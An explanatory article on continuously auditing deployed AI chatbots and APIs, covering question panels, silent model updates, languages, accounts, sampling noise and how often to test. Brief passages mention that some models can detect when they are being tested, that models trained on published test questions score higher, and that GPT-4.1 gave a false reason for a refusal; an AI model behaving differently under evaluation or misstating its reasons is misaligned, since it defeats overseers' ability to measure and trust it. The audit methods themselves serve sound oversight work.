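# Continuous auditing of deployed AI systems: sampling, version tracking and tests for change over time

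## What is a continuous audit, and why is one test not enough?

In a continuous audit, an outside auditor repeatedly tests an AI system that the public already uses. The auditor asks the system the same controlled questions at set intervals, keeps every answer with its date, and compares the answers over time. Researchers also call this longitudinal monitoring. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes programs that would query large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) every day or every week on a wide range of topics and record the responses.

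The auditor has black-box access, meaning they can see what goes into the system and what comes out, but not the model's internal numbers, hidden instructions or filters. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats this as the minimum access an audit needs. The fixed set of questions is called the panel, and one pass through it is called a round. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers a minute apart. Auditors therefore usually ask each question several times within a round, and each time is called a repeat. A panel of 400 questions with ten repeats gives 4,000 answers a round, and more than 200,000 in a year of weekly rounds.

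In accounting and IT, "continuous audit" has long meant automatic, ongoing checks of a company's controls and risks, and this older meaning still causes confusion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that AI developers have their own auditors use these checks. *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes a version for AI systems, in which software checks a system against norms and standards in nearly real time. Such checks usually run on company data, while the audits described here need only the access that a customer has.

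Most testing of AI systems takes other forms. A one-off audit also uses controlled questions, but only in a single period. In a pre-release evaluation, the developer or invited outsiders test a model before the public gets it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call such evaluations valuable but note that most take place in controlled environments and that some models can detect when they are being tested. A pre-release evaluation also covers only one version of one system. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed the public documents of nine AI providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the system now in use is the one described in the safety report.

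Providers can also monitor their own logs, which record real use at a scale no outsider can match. But users' questions change, so a rise in refusals may only mean that people have started asking about something else. A fixed panel of questions rules out that explanation but misses everything the panel doesn't cover. Logs are also hard to share. Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on passing on activity records that contain personal data, so the public mostly has to rely on the provider's account of what is in the logs.

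More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, replied that auditors with a badge and a desk make friends among the staff and find it harder to be critical. Auditors who stay outside avoid that problem but see much less.

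### What stands between a question and its answer

ChatGPT is a chat product, a website or app that adds its own instructions, filters, tools and memory to a model. Programs can instead send queries to a model through an application programming interface (API). Most audits use the API because a script can send thousands of questions through it overnight, but the results may not hold for the chat product.

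On either route, the model is only one part of what produces the answer. The table lists the main parts, and a provider can change any of them without telling anyone. Most of the table's cases come from Abraham and Bucknall.

| Part | What it does | How it can change or differ |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model instructions from the provider or developer, ahead of the user's message | The provider edits the text. Metaxa and Engler find that companies disclose such edits inconsistently |
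| Routing | Decides which model takes the request | A chat product can switch models in the middle of a conversation |
| Filters | Block or alter requests and answers that look harmful | Microsoft's Azure filters OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default; OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter |
| Retrieval and tools | Fetch web pages, documents or other data and add them to the input | The web changes daily, even if the provider touches nothing |
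| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, from which the model computes its answer | DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months |
| Serving hardware and software | Run the computation, often with the weights rounded to save money | The host Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it serves the model gpt-oss-120b; its competitor Groq does not |

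The model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs. Auditors can use logprobs to detect a change in the model that is too small to alter the wording of an answer.

An API user chooses an endpoint, which is one named model as served by one provider. The name may be a snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which the provider ties to one fixed version, or an alias, such as deepseek-chat, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. A silent change is one that the provider has not announced. Using a snapshot makes silent changes less likely but does not rule them out, because the filters and hardware around the weights can change while the name stays the same. Abraham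 and Bucknall stress that the name returned with an answer is only the provider's assertion.

### How one test goes out of date

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows that even a careful one-off audit can become hard to repeat within a year. In September 2025, four models, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, each played a venture investor deciding whether to invest in a startup and how much. Each model received the same pitch 5,400 times, with only the founder's name, gender and university varying. When Facchini returned in September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the DeepSeek model was no longer available from the service that had hosted it. Only OpenAI's snapshot was still available under its old name.

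That snapshot gave a different result. The funding advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, and the advantage of French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The prompts were identical to the byte. A joint test of all nine measured effects makes chance an unlikely explanation (p = 0.005), but none of the nine changes is statistically significant on its own when the sample is counted as the 36 founder names rather than the thousands of calls. The evidence therefore supports a change in the overall pattern more than any particular change. Facchini also cannot tell what caused it, and the 2025 software did not save the model name that the API returned.

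The advantage for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs that Facchini made with models from five providers, so a reader of the 2025 result would have had the direction right but the size wrong. The direction can also change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. A single test cannot show whether a result will keep its direction or reverse.

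This matters wherever a test result has legal force. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In Facchini's sample, three of four models were available for less than a year through the access route used to test them.

### Four reasons to keep measuring

Metaxa and Engler sum up the case for repeated audits with the acronym DEEP: LLMs are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) had already used the first two terms to describe the content that algorithms select for people.

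"Dynamic" means that a system's answers keep changing, even between announced updates. Some changes come from the random choice of words, some from unannounced training or edited system prompts, and some from the websites and databases that the model uses.

AI systems' answers are often ephemeral. Google's AI-written search summaries disappear when the user closes the page, and so do ChatGPT's replies to anyone who has not logged in. Logged-in users may keep a history, but the provider holds it. The bigger problem for research is that nobody can later find out what a system would have answered last month to a question that nobody asked at the time. Suppose a chatbot gave wrong advice on who may vote in a primary, and the provider corrected it a week later. A researcher who becomes curious after the election can test only the corrected system, which won't show what the chatbot would have said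 that week. With more money, an auditor can fix most weaknesses of an audit later, for example by using a larger panel or scoring stored answers better, but cannot recover a missed round. An auditor therefore has to start before knowing which question will matter.

"Embedded" means that people use the model through other software. Two services can advertise the same LLM but behave differently because their filters differ, and a small model running on a phone will not match a larger model from the same family running in a data center.

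A personalized answer depends on who asks. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others followed. These memories can store a user's name, job, location, preferences and earlier chats.

Of the four reasons, the dynamic and ephemeral nature of answers are direct reasons to repeat an audit. Embedding and personalization are mainly reasons to test in more products and from more accounts, which an auditor could do once. They also support repetition because the surrounding software and stored memories change.

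The main objection to continuous auditing is cost, and Metaxa and Engler concede that monitoring many models in many languages is expensive. A thorough outside review of every small update would not be sensible either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes running cheap automated measurements all the time to show when an earlier, deeper assessment has passed its "shelf life". That seems the most defensible role for a continuous audit, which is too shallow to replace a full examination.

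### From housing tests to chatbots

The method descends from tests for racial discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to document how landlords, employers and others treated Black and white people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for nationwide tests. A white tester and a minority tester, matched in age, gender, job and family circumstances, asked about the same housing, and researchers compared what the agents told and showed them.

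HUD's national study was an early long-running audit, with results in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. HUD's *Subtle Forms of Discrimination Still Exist for Minority Homeseekers* reports that researchers could not directly compare the 2000 and 2012 results, because the test method had changed and so had the market, as people moved their searches to the internet. They could describe only general trends. A change in method can also make an AI audit's results hard to compare from one day to the next. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, most likely because the researchers had put the items in a different order rather than because the chatbots had changed.

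Written applications later replaced many of the human testers. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four invented résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 job advertisements, and employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50 percent more often than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers then began auditing online platforms. Teaching slides from Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, list Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google's ads were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) set out research methods for detecting discrimination on internet platforms. Auditors used "sock puppets", programs that pose as users, or recruited volunteers. The news organization The Markup had a panel of people install a browser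 that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them.

A few of these audits had follow-ups. Gender Shades measured how well commercial face-analysis software worked on people of different skin tones, and its follow-ups helped companies reduce, but not eliminate, their errors on darker skin. Successive investigations of housing advertisements on Facebook kept finding violations of anti-discrimination law. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) credit both with changing products and policies. They add that such follow-ups have often been one-off audits done a second time, and that most auditors still test only once.

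### Who runs continuous audits, and what they must decide

University researchers run some of the most open continuous audits. Dai and colleagues, for example, built AI Watchman to track refusals, and its results are on a public website. Journalists and news-rating firms test chatbots for their readers. Early in 2025 the BBC gave four AI assistants its own articles and found that 19 percent of the answers introduced factual errors. Late that year NewsGuard found that ten leading models affirmed false news claims 35 percent of the time. Each figure describes one moment and becomes part of a continuous audit only if someone repeats the test in the same way. The stampr-AI project monitors APIs for changes in a model's "fingerprint", the pattern of outputs that identifies it.

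Companies that build products on someone else's model perhaps have the strongest practical need for continuous audits, because the provider decides when the model changes and the company is responsible for the results. Regulators have so far mostly asked others to do the testing. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires monitoring of high-risk systems after they reach the market. Facchini would repeat audits when the model changes instead of on a fixed schedule. That only works if providers announce the changes or somebody outside detects them.

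The auditor makes a series of decisions, each of which limits the later ones. The first are the choice of panel, its languages and the accounts that send it. The time between rounds determines how long a change can go unnoticed, and the number of repeats determines how small a change the auditor can distinguish from the model's ordinary randomness. The auditor then has to turn the answers into data. For example, a refusal, meaning an answer that declines all or part of a request, may be an open "I can't help with that", an error code, or an unmarked omission in a summary. The rule for counting refusals has to stay the same for years. The auditor also has to record which version answered, as far as the provider reveals it.

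To compare two rounds, an auditor needs a two-sample test, which calculates how surprising the difference would be if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. The auditor can test for any change in the served model or for a change in one behavior, such as the refusal rate on a single topic. Either way there will be false alarms, which are reports of change where nothing changed. An auditor who tests each of 400 questions separately at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about twenty false alarms in a round even if the system has not changed. After the statistical tests, the auditor still has to consider whether an API result applies to the chat product and whether the provider has helped, obstructed or misled the audit before deciding how much to claim.

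## Which questions are asked, in which languages and from which accounts?

No outsider can ask a chatbot everything that its users ask, so every audit relies on a sample, as a poll does. The population is whatever the auditor wants to make a claim about. For a chat product, it includes the topics people raise, how they phrase their questions, the languages they write in, and the people, whose accounts differ in settings and history. The frame is the list the auditor draws from, such as an encyclopedia's articles or a collection of real chats. The results can't cover anything the frame leaves out, however many questions the auditor asks.

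The population of questions, languages and accounts matters when an auditor wants to say how often a chatbot refuses, makes mistakes or takes sides. An auditor who wants to know only whether the provider has swapped the model can ignore that population and use whichever inputs produce the largest change in output after a swap.

### How AI Watchman built its panel

Dai and colleagues have published each step in building the panel for AI Watchman. They wanted to know which social issues models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to write about.

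The researchers took their topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, which publishes a list of the subjects it studies. They dropped some that concerned Pew's internal projects and sorted the remaining 401 by hand into 51 categories. Pew's list reflects an American view of what matters, so they added a 52nd category of 20 topics that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web.

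Next they searched Wikipedia for each of the 421 topics and kept ten pages per topic. Some searches returned irrelevant articles. "U.S. Global Image", for instance, brought up one on image segmentation, a technique for processing pictures. For such topics they had GPT-4o suggest three other search terms and then picked ten pages by hand. One author checked the pages for relevance. Because many pages came up under more than one topic, the final panel has 3,121 different pages.

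Wikipedia pages change, so Dai and colleagues recorded each page's revision number, which identifies one saved version. They then translated every page into Chinese with Microsoft's Azure translation service, and an author fluent in both languages spot-checked the translations. Each prompt was "repeat after me:", or its Chinese equivalent, followed by the text of a page.

Every prompt in this format makes the same request, so the auditor can compare topics without worrying that one question was ruder or vaguer than another. The right answer is the input itself, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is true or fair. Wikipedia's neutral tone also makes refusals caused by swearing or slanted arguments less likely.

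This method is less realistic, however, because few users ask a chatbot to repeat an article. A model might refuse to copy out the page "Medical abortion" but still explain how abortion pills work, or do the reverse. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, measured how often models refuse to engage in political criticism. That is closer to something a user might want. A low refusal rate on one of these tests does not imply a low rate on the other.

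The format itself also causes refusals. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. From August 15, 2025, AI Watchman cut such texts to 19,000 characters and tried again, but length still accounted for 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Models gave copyright as the reason for other refusals, although Wikipedia's license allows copying. The stated reasons are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 refused the page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, but the data contain more than 380 instances in which it repeated a longer text.

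Much of GPT-4.1's refusal rate may therefore be due to the copying of long texts rather than to social issues. AI Watchman is better at showing that a model's treatment of a topic has changed than how often the model refuses to discuss it. But even a change could come from the format, because a new rule against copying long texts would most affect the topics with the longest articles. Long pages on uncontroversial subjects can serve as a control. If refusals rise on those pages too, the topic is probably not the cause.

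### Why an average over topics is not what users experience

AI Watchman's category for elections contains 25 topics, while abortion and gun policy have one each. A simple average over the panel therefore gives elections far more weight than gun policy because of how Pew categorizes its research. Giving every category the same number of questions would not solve this, because people ask about some subjects more often than others.

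To estimate how often users meet a refusal, the auditor needs each topic's share of real use, *w*, as well as its refusal rate, *r*:

*overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ*

The choice of weights can change the result severalfold. In Dai and colleagues' data, DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the English pages on topics sensitive in China but only 2.5 percent of English pages overall. About 5 percent of the topics are sensitive. If they also supply about 5 percent of the pages, the refusal rate on all other pages must be about 1 percent. With no change in DeepSeek's behavior, the overall rate would then be about 1 percent for users who almost never raise the sensitive topics and about 7 percent for users who raise them in a fifth of their questions.

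Providers can calculate from their logs how much weight each topic should get, but outsiders have only rough substitutes, such as collections of chats that volunteers have shared. An outside audit is therefore more reliable when it reports a rate for each topic. If it also gives a single overall rate, readers need to know which weights it used.

Drawing a set number of questions from each topic, which statisticians call stratifying, ensures that no topic is left out. But ten pages is a small sample for a topic. When GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent in September 2025, the whole rise came from two pages. An auditor who cares about a rarely raised topic should include more questions on it than its share of use justifies, then use the weights to correct the total.

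### Languages and phrasings

Dai and colleagues translated English Wikipedia pages into Chinese instead of collecting Chinese ones, because English and Chinese articles on the same subject differ. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the pages in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, but not the same ones. Among the sensitive topics, it refused freedom of speech and liberalism in China more often when prompted in English, and the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule more often when prompted in Chinese. In an early trial in February 2025, DeepSeek refused to answer when asked about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but answered in Russian.

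An audit in a single language can miss such differences. It may also miss the users who are worst affected. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which prompts in the languages of countries with less press freedom drew answers more favorable to those countries' governments. Translation has limits, because a translated English article is not what a Chinese speaker would type. Each added language also requires someone who can read the answers. Dai and colleagues could include Chinese because one of them is a native speaker.

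Within one language, a single missing word can change the outcome. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, the shopping chatbot in Amazon's app. They started with questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers had asked. They used Multi-VALUE, a program whose rules are based on linguists' data, to rewrite each question in five other dialects of English. They then removed capital letters and punctuation and added typing errors, which gave them 720 prompts.

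When a question about a particular product contained the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed on 6 of 108 prompts (6 percent). When the question left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, it failed on 25 of 36 (69 percent) and searched for other products instead. An audit that used only Amazon's own wording would have missed this difference, as well as Rufus's reply to a mistyped question about OLED televisions, in which it praised the vintage look of "Olde TVs".

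A paraphrase can easily change more than the auditor intended. Harvey and colleagues found that when paid workers rewrote a set of tweets from African American English into standard English, they often removed the swearing too. Earlier audits that used these pairs may therefore have partly measured how models react to swearing. Harvey and colleagues also advise against having an LLM write the dialect versions, because LLMs exaggerate a dialect's features. But their own tool left many questions unchanged in Chicano English, and altered some so heavily in Appalachian English that the researchers discarded and regenerated them.

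In a continuous audit, it is practical for auditors to write several versions of each question, check each version with people who speak that way, and reuse the same versions in every round. Comparing the answers shows how much the wording matters, but it does not make up for missing topics, because paraphrases of a question all cover the same topic.

### A fixed panel, a fresh one or a mixture

An auditor can ask the same questions in every round or draw new ones from the same frame each time. A fixed panel is much better at detecting small changes, because each question serves as its own point of comparison. The size of the advantage depends on how closely a question's result in one round predicts its result in the next. If that correlation is *ρ*, the variation between questions is *σ²* and each round has *n* questions, then the variance of the measured change is:

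*fixed panel: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n*

*fresh panel: 2σ²/n*

With a correlation of 0.9, the fixed panel needs only a tenth as many questions for the same precision.

AI Watchman's results suggest that the correlation between rounds can be very high. DeepSeek refused about 84 of the 3,121 Chinese pages, and only three pages switched between refusal and answer at any point in the study. If the researchers had drawn 3,121 new pages for each round, chance alone would typically have changed the number of refusals by about ten between rounds. GPT-4.1 switched on 173 pages, so a fixed panel helps less with that model.

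Fixed panels of questions go out of date, however. AI Watchman's most recent election topic is the 2024 election, so its panel has no topic for the 2026 midterms. Some refusals also depend on the date. GPT-4.1's stated reason for refusing to repeat some pages was that they described events from 2024 and 2025 that it could not verify. A model trained on later data might repeat those pages, which would lower the refusal rate without any change in policy. Questions about products, prices or officeholders go out of date even faster, as do tests of news accuracy, which have to follow the false claims currently in circulation.

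The questions in a fixed panel can also leak into training data. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models score higher on tests when they have seen the questions, or close paraphrases of them, in training. AI Watchman's whole panel is public, so other researchers can check and reuse it, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or not. Keeping the questions private helps only partly, because the auditor still has to send them to the provider.

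Surveys of people often deal with an ageing sample by rotation, replacing part of it each round. The US Current Population Survey, which produces the monthly unemployment rate, keeps about three-quarters of its households from one month to the next and replaces the rest. An AI audit can rotate its questions in the same way and measure change only on the questions that two rounds share. The table compares two consecutive rounds and assumes a correlation of 0.9.

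| Panel | Questions per round for equal precision | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | Shows small changes, even years apart | Ages, and may leak into training data |
| Rotating, a quarter replaced each round | 133 | Stays current and still shows small changes | After four rounds no original question is left, so long comparisons need a chain of shorter ones |
| Fresh | 1,000 | Follows current events and is hard to train on | The luck of the draw can hide a real change |

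For most audits, the best choice is probably to repeat a fixed core of questions and add a smaller set of new ones in each round. The new questions have to be drawn from the same sampling frame by the same procedure, or the auditor will mistake a difference in the questions for a difference in the model. New questions drawn this way can also reveal leakage. If a model keeps improving on the published core but not on the new questions, the developer has probably trained on the core.

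### The account is part of the question

AI Watchman sends its prompts through APIs, where each request arrives without any history, but a chat product may take into account who is asking. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how much this can affect the answers. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own logged-in accounts and copied the answers into a survey. They also sent the same prompts to the same models through the API.

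Answers varied much more across the real accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, the API version included Tesla 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 percent. On one medical question with four possible answers, each answer appeared in at least one user's session.

Memory and history probably explain some of this, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of the system prompts and other software that the chat products add and the API calls lacked. The researchers also deliberately chose benchmark questions on which the models' answers already varied. Still, the results show why an auditor should not change accounts during a continuous audit, since new accounts could change the answers even if the provider had changed nothing.

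Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to keep differences between accounts from affecting their results. They created eleven accounts, five for ChatGPT, three for Claude and three for Gemini. Accounts with the same provider had the same paid subscription and settings, with memory and chat history switched off. Each trial started in a new browser profile, every question went into a new chat, and all requests came from the same network. The researchers repeated each question five times and rotated the repeats among the accounts, so that no single account could determine the result. Because they used only one subscription tier per provider, the findings apply only to that tier, and users on other plans may get a different model.

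Location needs similar care. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave each test account an internet address that appeared to belong to an American home, and matched the account's language and time zone to that address. TikTok banned one account after the first day, when its address appeared to be outside the United States. Auditors who want to know what a chatbot tells voters in different countries will need the same precautions.

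Even identical accounts may not get the same system, because a provider can release a change to some users before others. If a new version has reached 10 percent of accounts, chosen at random, an auditor with one account has a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and an auditor with five has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵). The true chance with five may be lower, because accounts on the same plan and network could easily land in the same group. If answers change in only one or two accounts, a staged release is a likely explanation, but the auditor can notice this pattern only by recording which account received each answer.

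### Test accounts and real users' sessions

Switching memory off makes an audit easier to repeat but less like ordinary use. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software projects, only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. People who do not know a setting exists are unlikely to have changed it, so an audit with memory off may describe a version of the product that few of them use.

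Researchers can instead give test accounts a user history. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in five commercial AI products, did this with invented users and compared three memory settings. It used the products' websites because the APIs do not include long-term memory. A researcher logged in to each account by hand and solved the CAPTCHAs before a program asked the questions. In a continuous audit, someone would have to log in by hand again whenever a login expired.

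Repeated questioning can also influence later answers, because an account that receives hundreds of questions about abortion, elections and Taiwan every week will soon have an unusual memory. The auditor can avoid this by restoring the account's original memory and history before each round. Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's Rufus from one new account and cleared the chat history after every question. Rufus gave the same answer whenever they repeated a prompt, so they could be fairly sure that differences between answers came from the wording of the prompts. They did not test how Rufus treats a customer with ten years of purchases.

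Invented users can also be unrealistic in ways that are hard to see. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) calls traditional sock puppets "flat" because they follow fixed rules and behave predictably, and proposes having AI agents run them instead. But more varied behavior is not necessarily more realistic. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried three kinds of simulated user. Two received excerpts from other people's real chats, and their recommendations varied less than those in real accounts. The third received a short written profile, and its recommendations tended to vary more than those in real accounts. AI agents would also complicate a continuous audit, because the test accounts would change if the model behind the agents changed.

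Researchers can obtain sessions from real users, whose accounts have real histories, in two ways. One is to ask people to submit set questions from their own accounts, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did. Everyone then asks the same questions, but people tire quickly. The study had only 13 prompts because participants in a pilot gave up on longer surveys, and few volunteers would submit 400 questions every week. Those who left would also differ from those who stayed, so a change in who took part could look like a change in the chatbot.

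The other way is to collect existing chats. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 80 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records and donated them to researchers. The records held 1,058 conversations, in which 2,050 messages led ChatGPT to update its memory. Donated chats show what people actually ask and what the product remembers about them, but the questions vary, as they do in a provider's logs.

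Donated chats are therefore more useful for designing a continuous audit than for replacing one. They can supply realistic questions, rough topic weights and believable memories for test accounts. The regular rounds can run on a few clean accounts and a few with fixed, invented histories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest checking simulated users against real sessions, and an auditor could repeat that check about once a year with a short list of questions.

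## How often, and how many times, should each question be asked?

Once the panel and accounts are set up, the auditor has to decide how many times to ask each question in a round and how long to wait between rounds. Both decisions depend on how much the answers vary when nobody has changed the system.

### Why identical questions get different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. The model computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how the software turns these scores into probabilities:

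*P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

At a temperature of 1, the software draws each token from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures raise the chance of picking the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. If a model gives "Sure" a 51 percent chance of starting its answer and "Sorry" 49 percent, it will refuse about half the time at a temperature of 1 but should never refuse at zero.

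Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave one of Alibaba's open Qwen models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

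The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The answer an auditor gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

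When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. On a commercial API, only the provider can turn on such an option. Hardware adds further variation because providers are likely to send successive requests to different processors, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

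Some auditors set the temperature to zero to reduce the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this, partly because it changes the behavior under study. A temperature of zero also turns rates into all-or-nothing results. Suppose a model answers a question with one word, and says "no" 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At zero it would always say "no", so the auditor would miss a rise to 90 percent, while a shift from 51 to 49 percent would look like a complete reversal. Some noise would also remain. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 7.8 percent of prompts switched between refusal and compliance at temperature zero, compared with 19.4 percent at 1. It is usually better to keep the temperature that ordinary users get and reduce the noise by repeating each question.

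### How many repeats are enough

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model refuses question *i*. A single answer to that question has a variance of *pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)*, which is highest, at 0.25, when the model refuses half the time, and zero when it always or never refuses. Call the average of this variance over the panel *v*, and let *s²* be the variance of the refusal probabilities between questions. If the auditor draws *n* fresh questions and asks each one *R* times, the round's average refusal rate has this variance:

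*one round, fresh questions: (s² + v/R)/n*

Repeats reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Four repeats then halve the variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

A fixed panel removes this limit when the auditor compares two rounds, because each question's own refusal probability cancels in the subtraction. If the system has not changed, the variances of the measured change are:

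*fresh questions in each round: 2(s² + v/R)/n*

*fixed panel: 2v/(nR)*

This agrees with the earlier formula for a fixed panel. The variance in that formula depends on the correlation between rounds, and more repeats raise that correlation.

Suppose a topic has ten borderline questions, each of which the model refuses half the time. If an auditor asks each question once in each of two rounds, the variance of the change in refusal rate is 2 × 0.25/10 = 0.05, so the standard error is √0.05 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points. If the auditor asks each question twenty times per round, the standard error is 5 points.

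| Repeats | Answers per round | Standard error of the change | Change the auditor would detect 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 points | 63 points |
| 5 | 50 | 10 points | 28 points |
| 10 | 100 | 7 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 200 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |

The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, from Miller's formula for a test at the usual 5 percent threshold. The figures for one repeat are rough because the formula is inaccurate with only ten answers, but they show that an auditor using one repeat would usually miss a rise in refusals from 50 to 70 percent.

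Asking 200 such questions once each would give the same standard error as asking ten of them twenty times each, at about the same cost, and would cover more of the topic. To measure a broad topic, an auditor should add questions before adding repeats. Repeats matter more when the topic has few good questions, or when the auditor wants to know which question's answers changed.

The right margin of error also depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "prediction noise", the variation between answers to the same question, from "data noise", which comes from having picked these questions rather than others. Prediction noise is enough for a claim about the ten questions themselves. If the auditor wants to claim that refusals have risen on the whole topic, data noise matters too, because the change may be larger on some questions than on others. Let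 *ω²* be the variance of the true change between questions. The variance of the measured change is then:

*(ω² + 2v/R)/n*

Repeats do not change the first term, so an auditor who treats 200 answers to ten questions as answers to 200 separate questions will be too confident about the topic.

Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that random variation in a model's answers (prediction noise) was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so it was worth asking each question more than once. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models had to score about 11 points apart for the difference to be significant when Wang ignored that they had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeats reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. The gain could be greater when comparing two rounds of the same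 model, because their answers should be more alike than those of two different models.

Published advice on the number of repeats varies because the repeats serve different purposes. *The Instability of Safety* found that a single answer misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts. To find out what a model usually does with a prompt, it recommends at least three repeats, or ten or more before a decision to deploy the model. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25, based on preliminary research. That seems reasonable for a topic with ten questions but is too few for a single borderline question, where even twenty repeats leave a standard error of 16 percentage points on the measured change. Dai and colleagues used 100 when they followed up on a few abortion pages.

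### How far apart the rounds should be

If a change lasts *L* days and the rounds are *D* days apart, the chance that a round falls within it is *L/D*, or 100 percent if *L* is at least as long as *D*. A weekly audit has a 29 percent chance of catching a change that lasts two days. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose in September 2025 and returned to their earlier level a week later. A monthly audit would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the rise. A permanent change will still be present at the next round, but the auditor learns of it half an interval late on average.

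An auditor can run rounds more often without sending more queries. For example, an auditor who asks each question 21 times a week can do so all on Monday or ask it three times every day. Pooling the daily answers gives a weekly average that is just as precise, and the daily answers also show roughly when a large change happened. Small daily rounds are therefore usually better for an automated API audit. Weekly rounds make more sense for a chat product if someone has to log in by hand each time.

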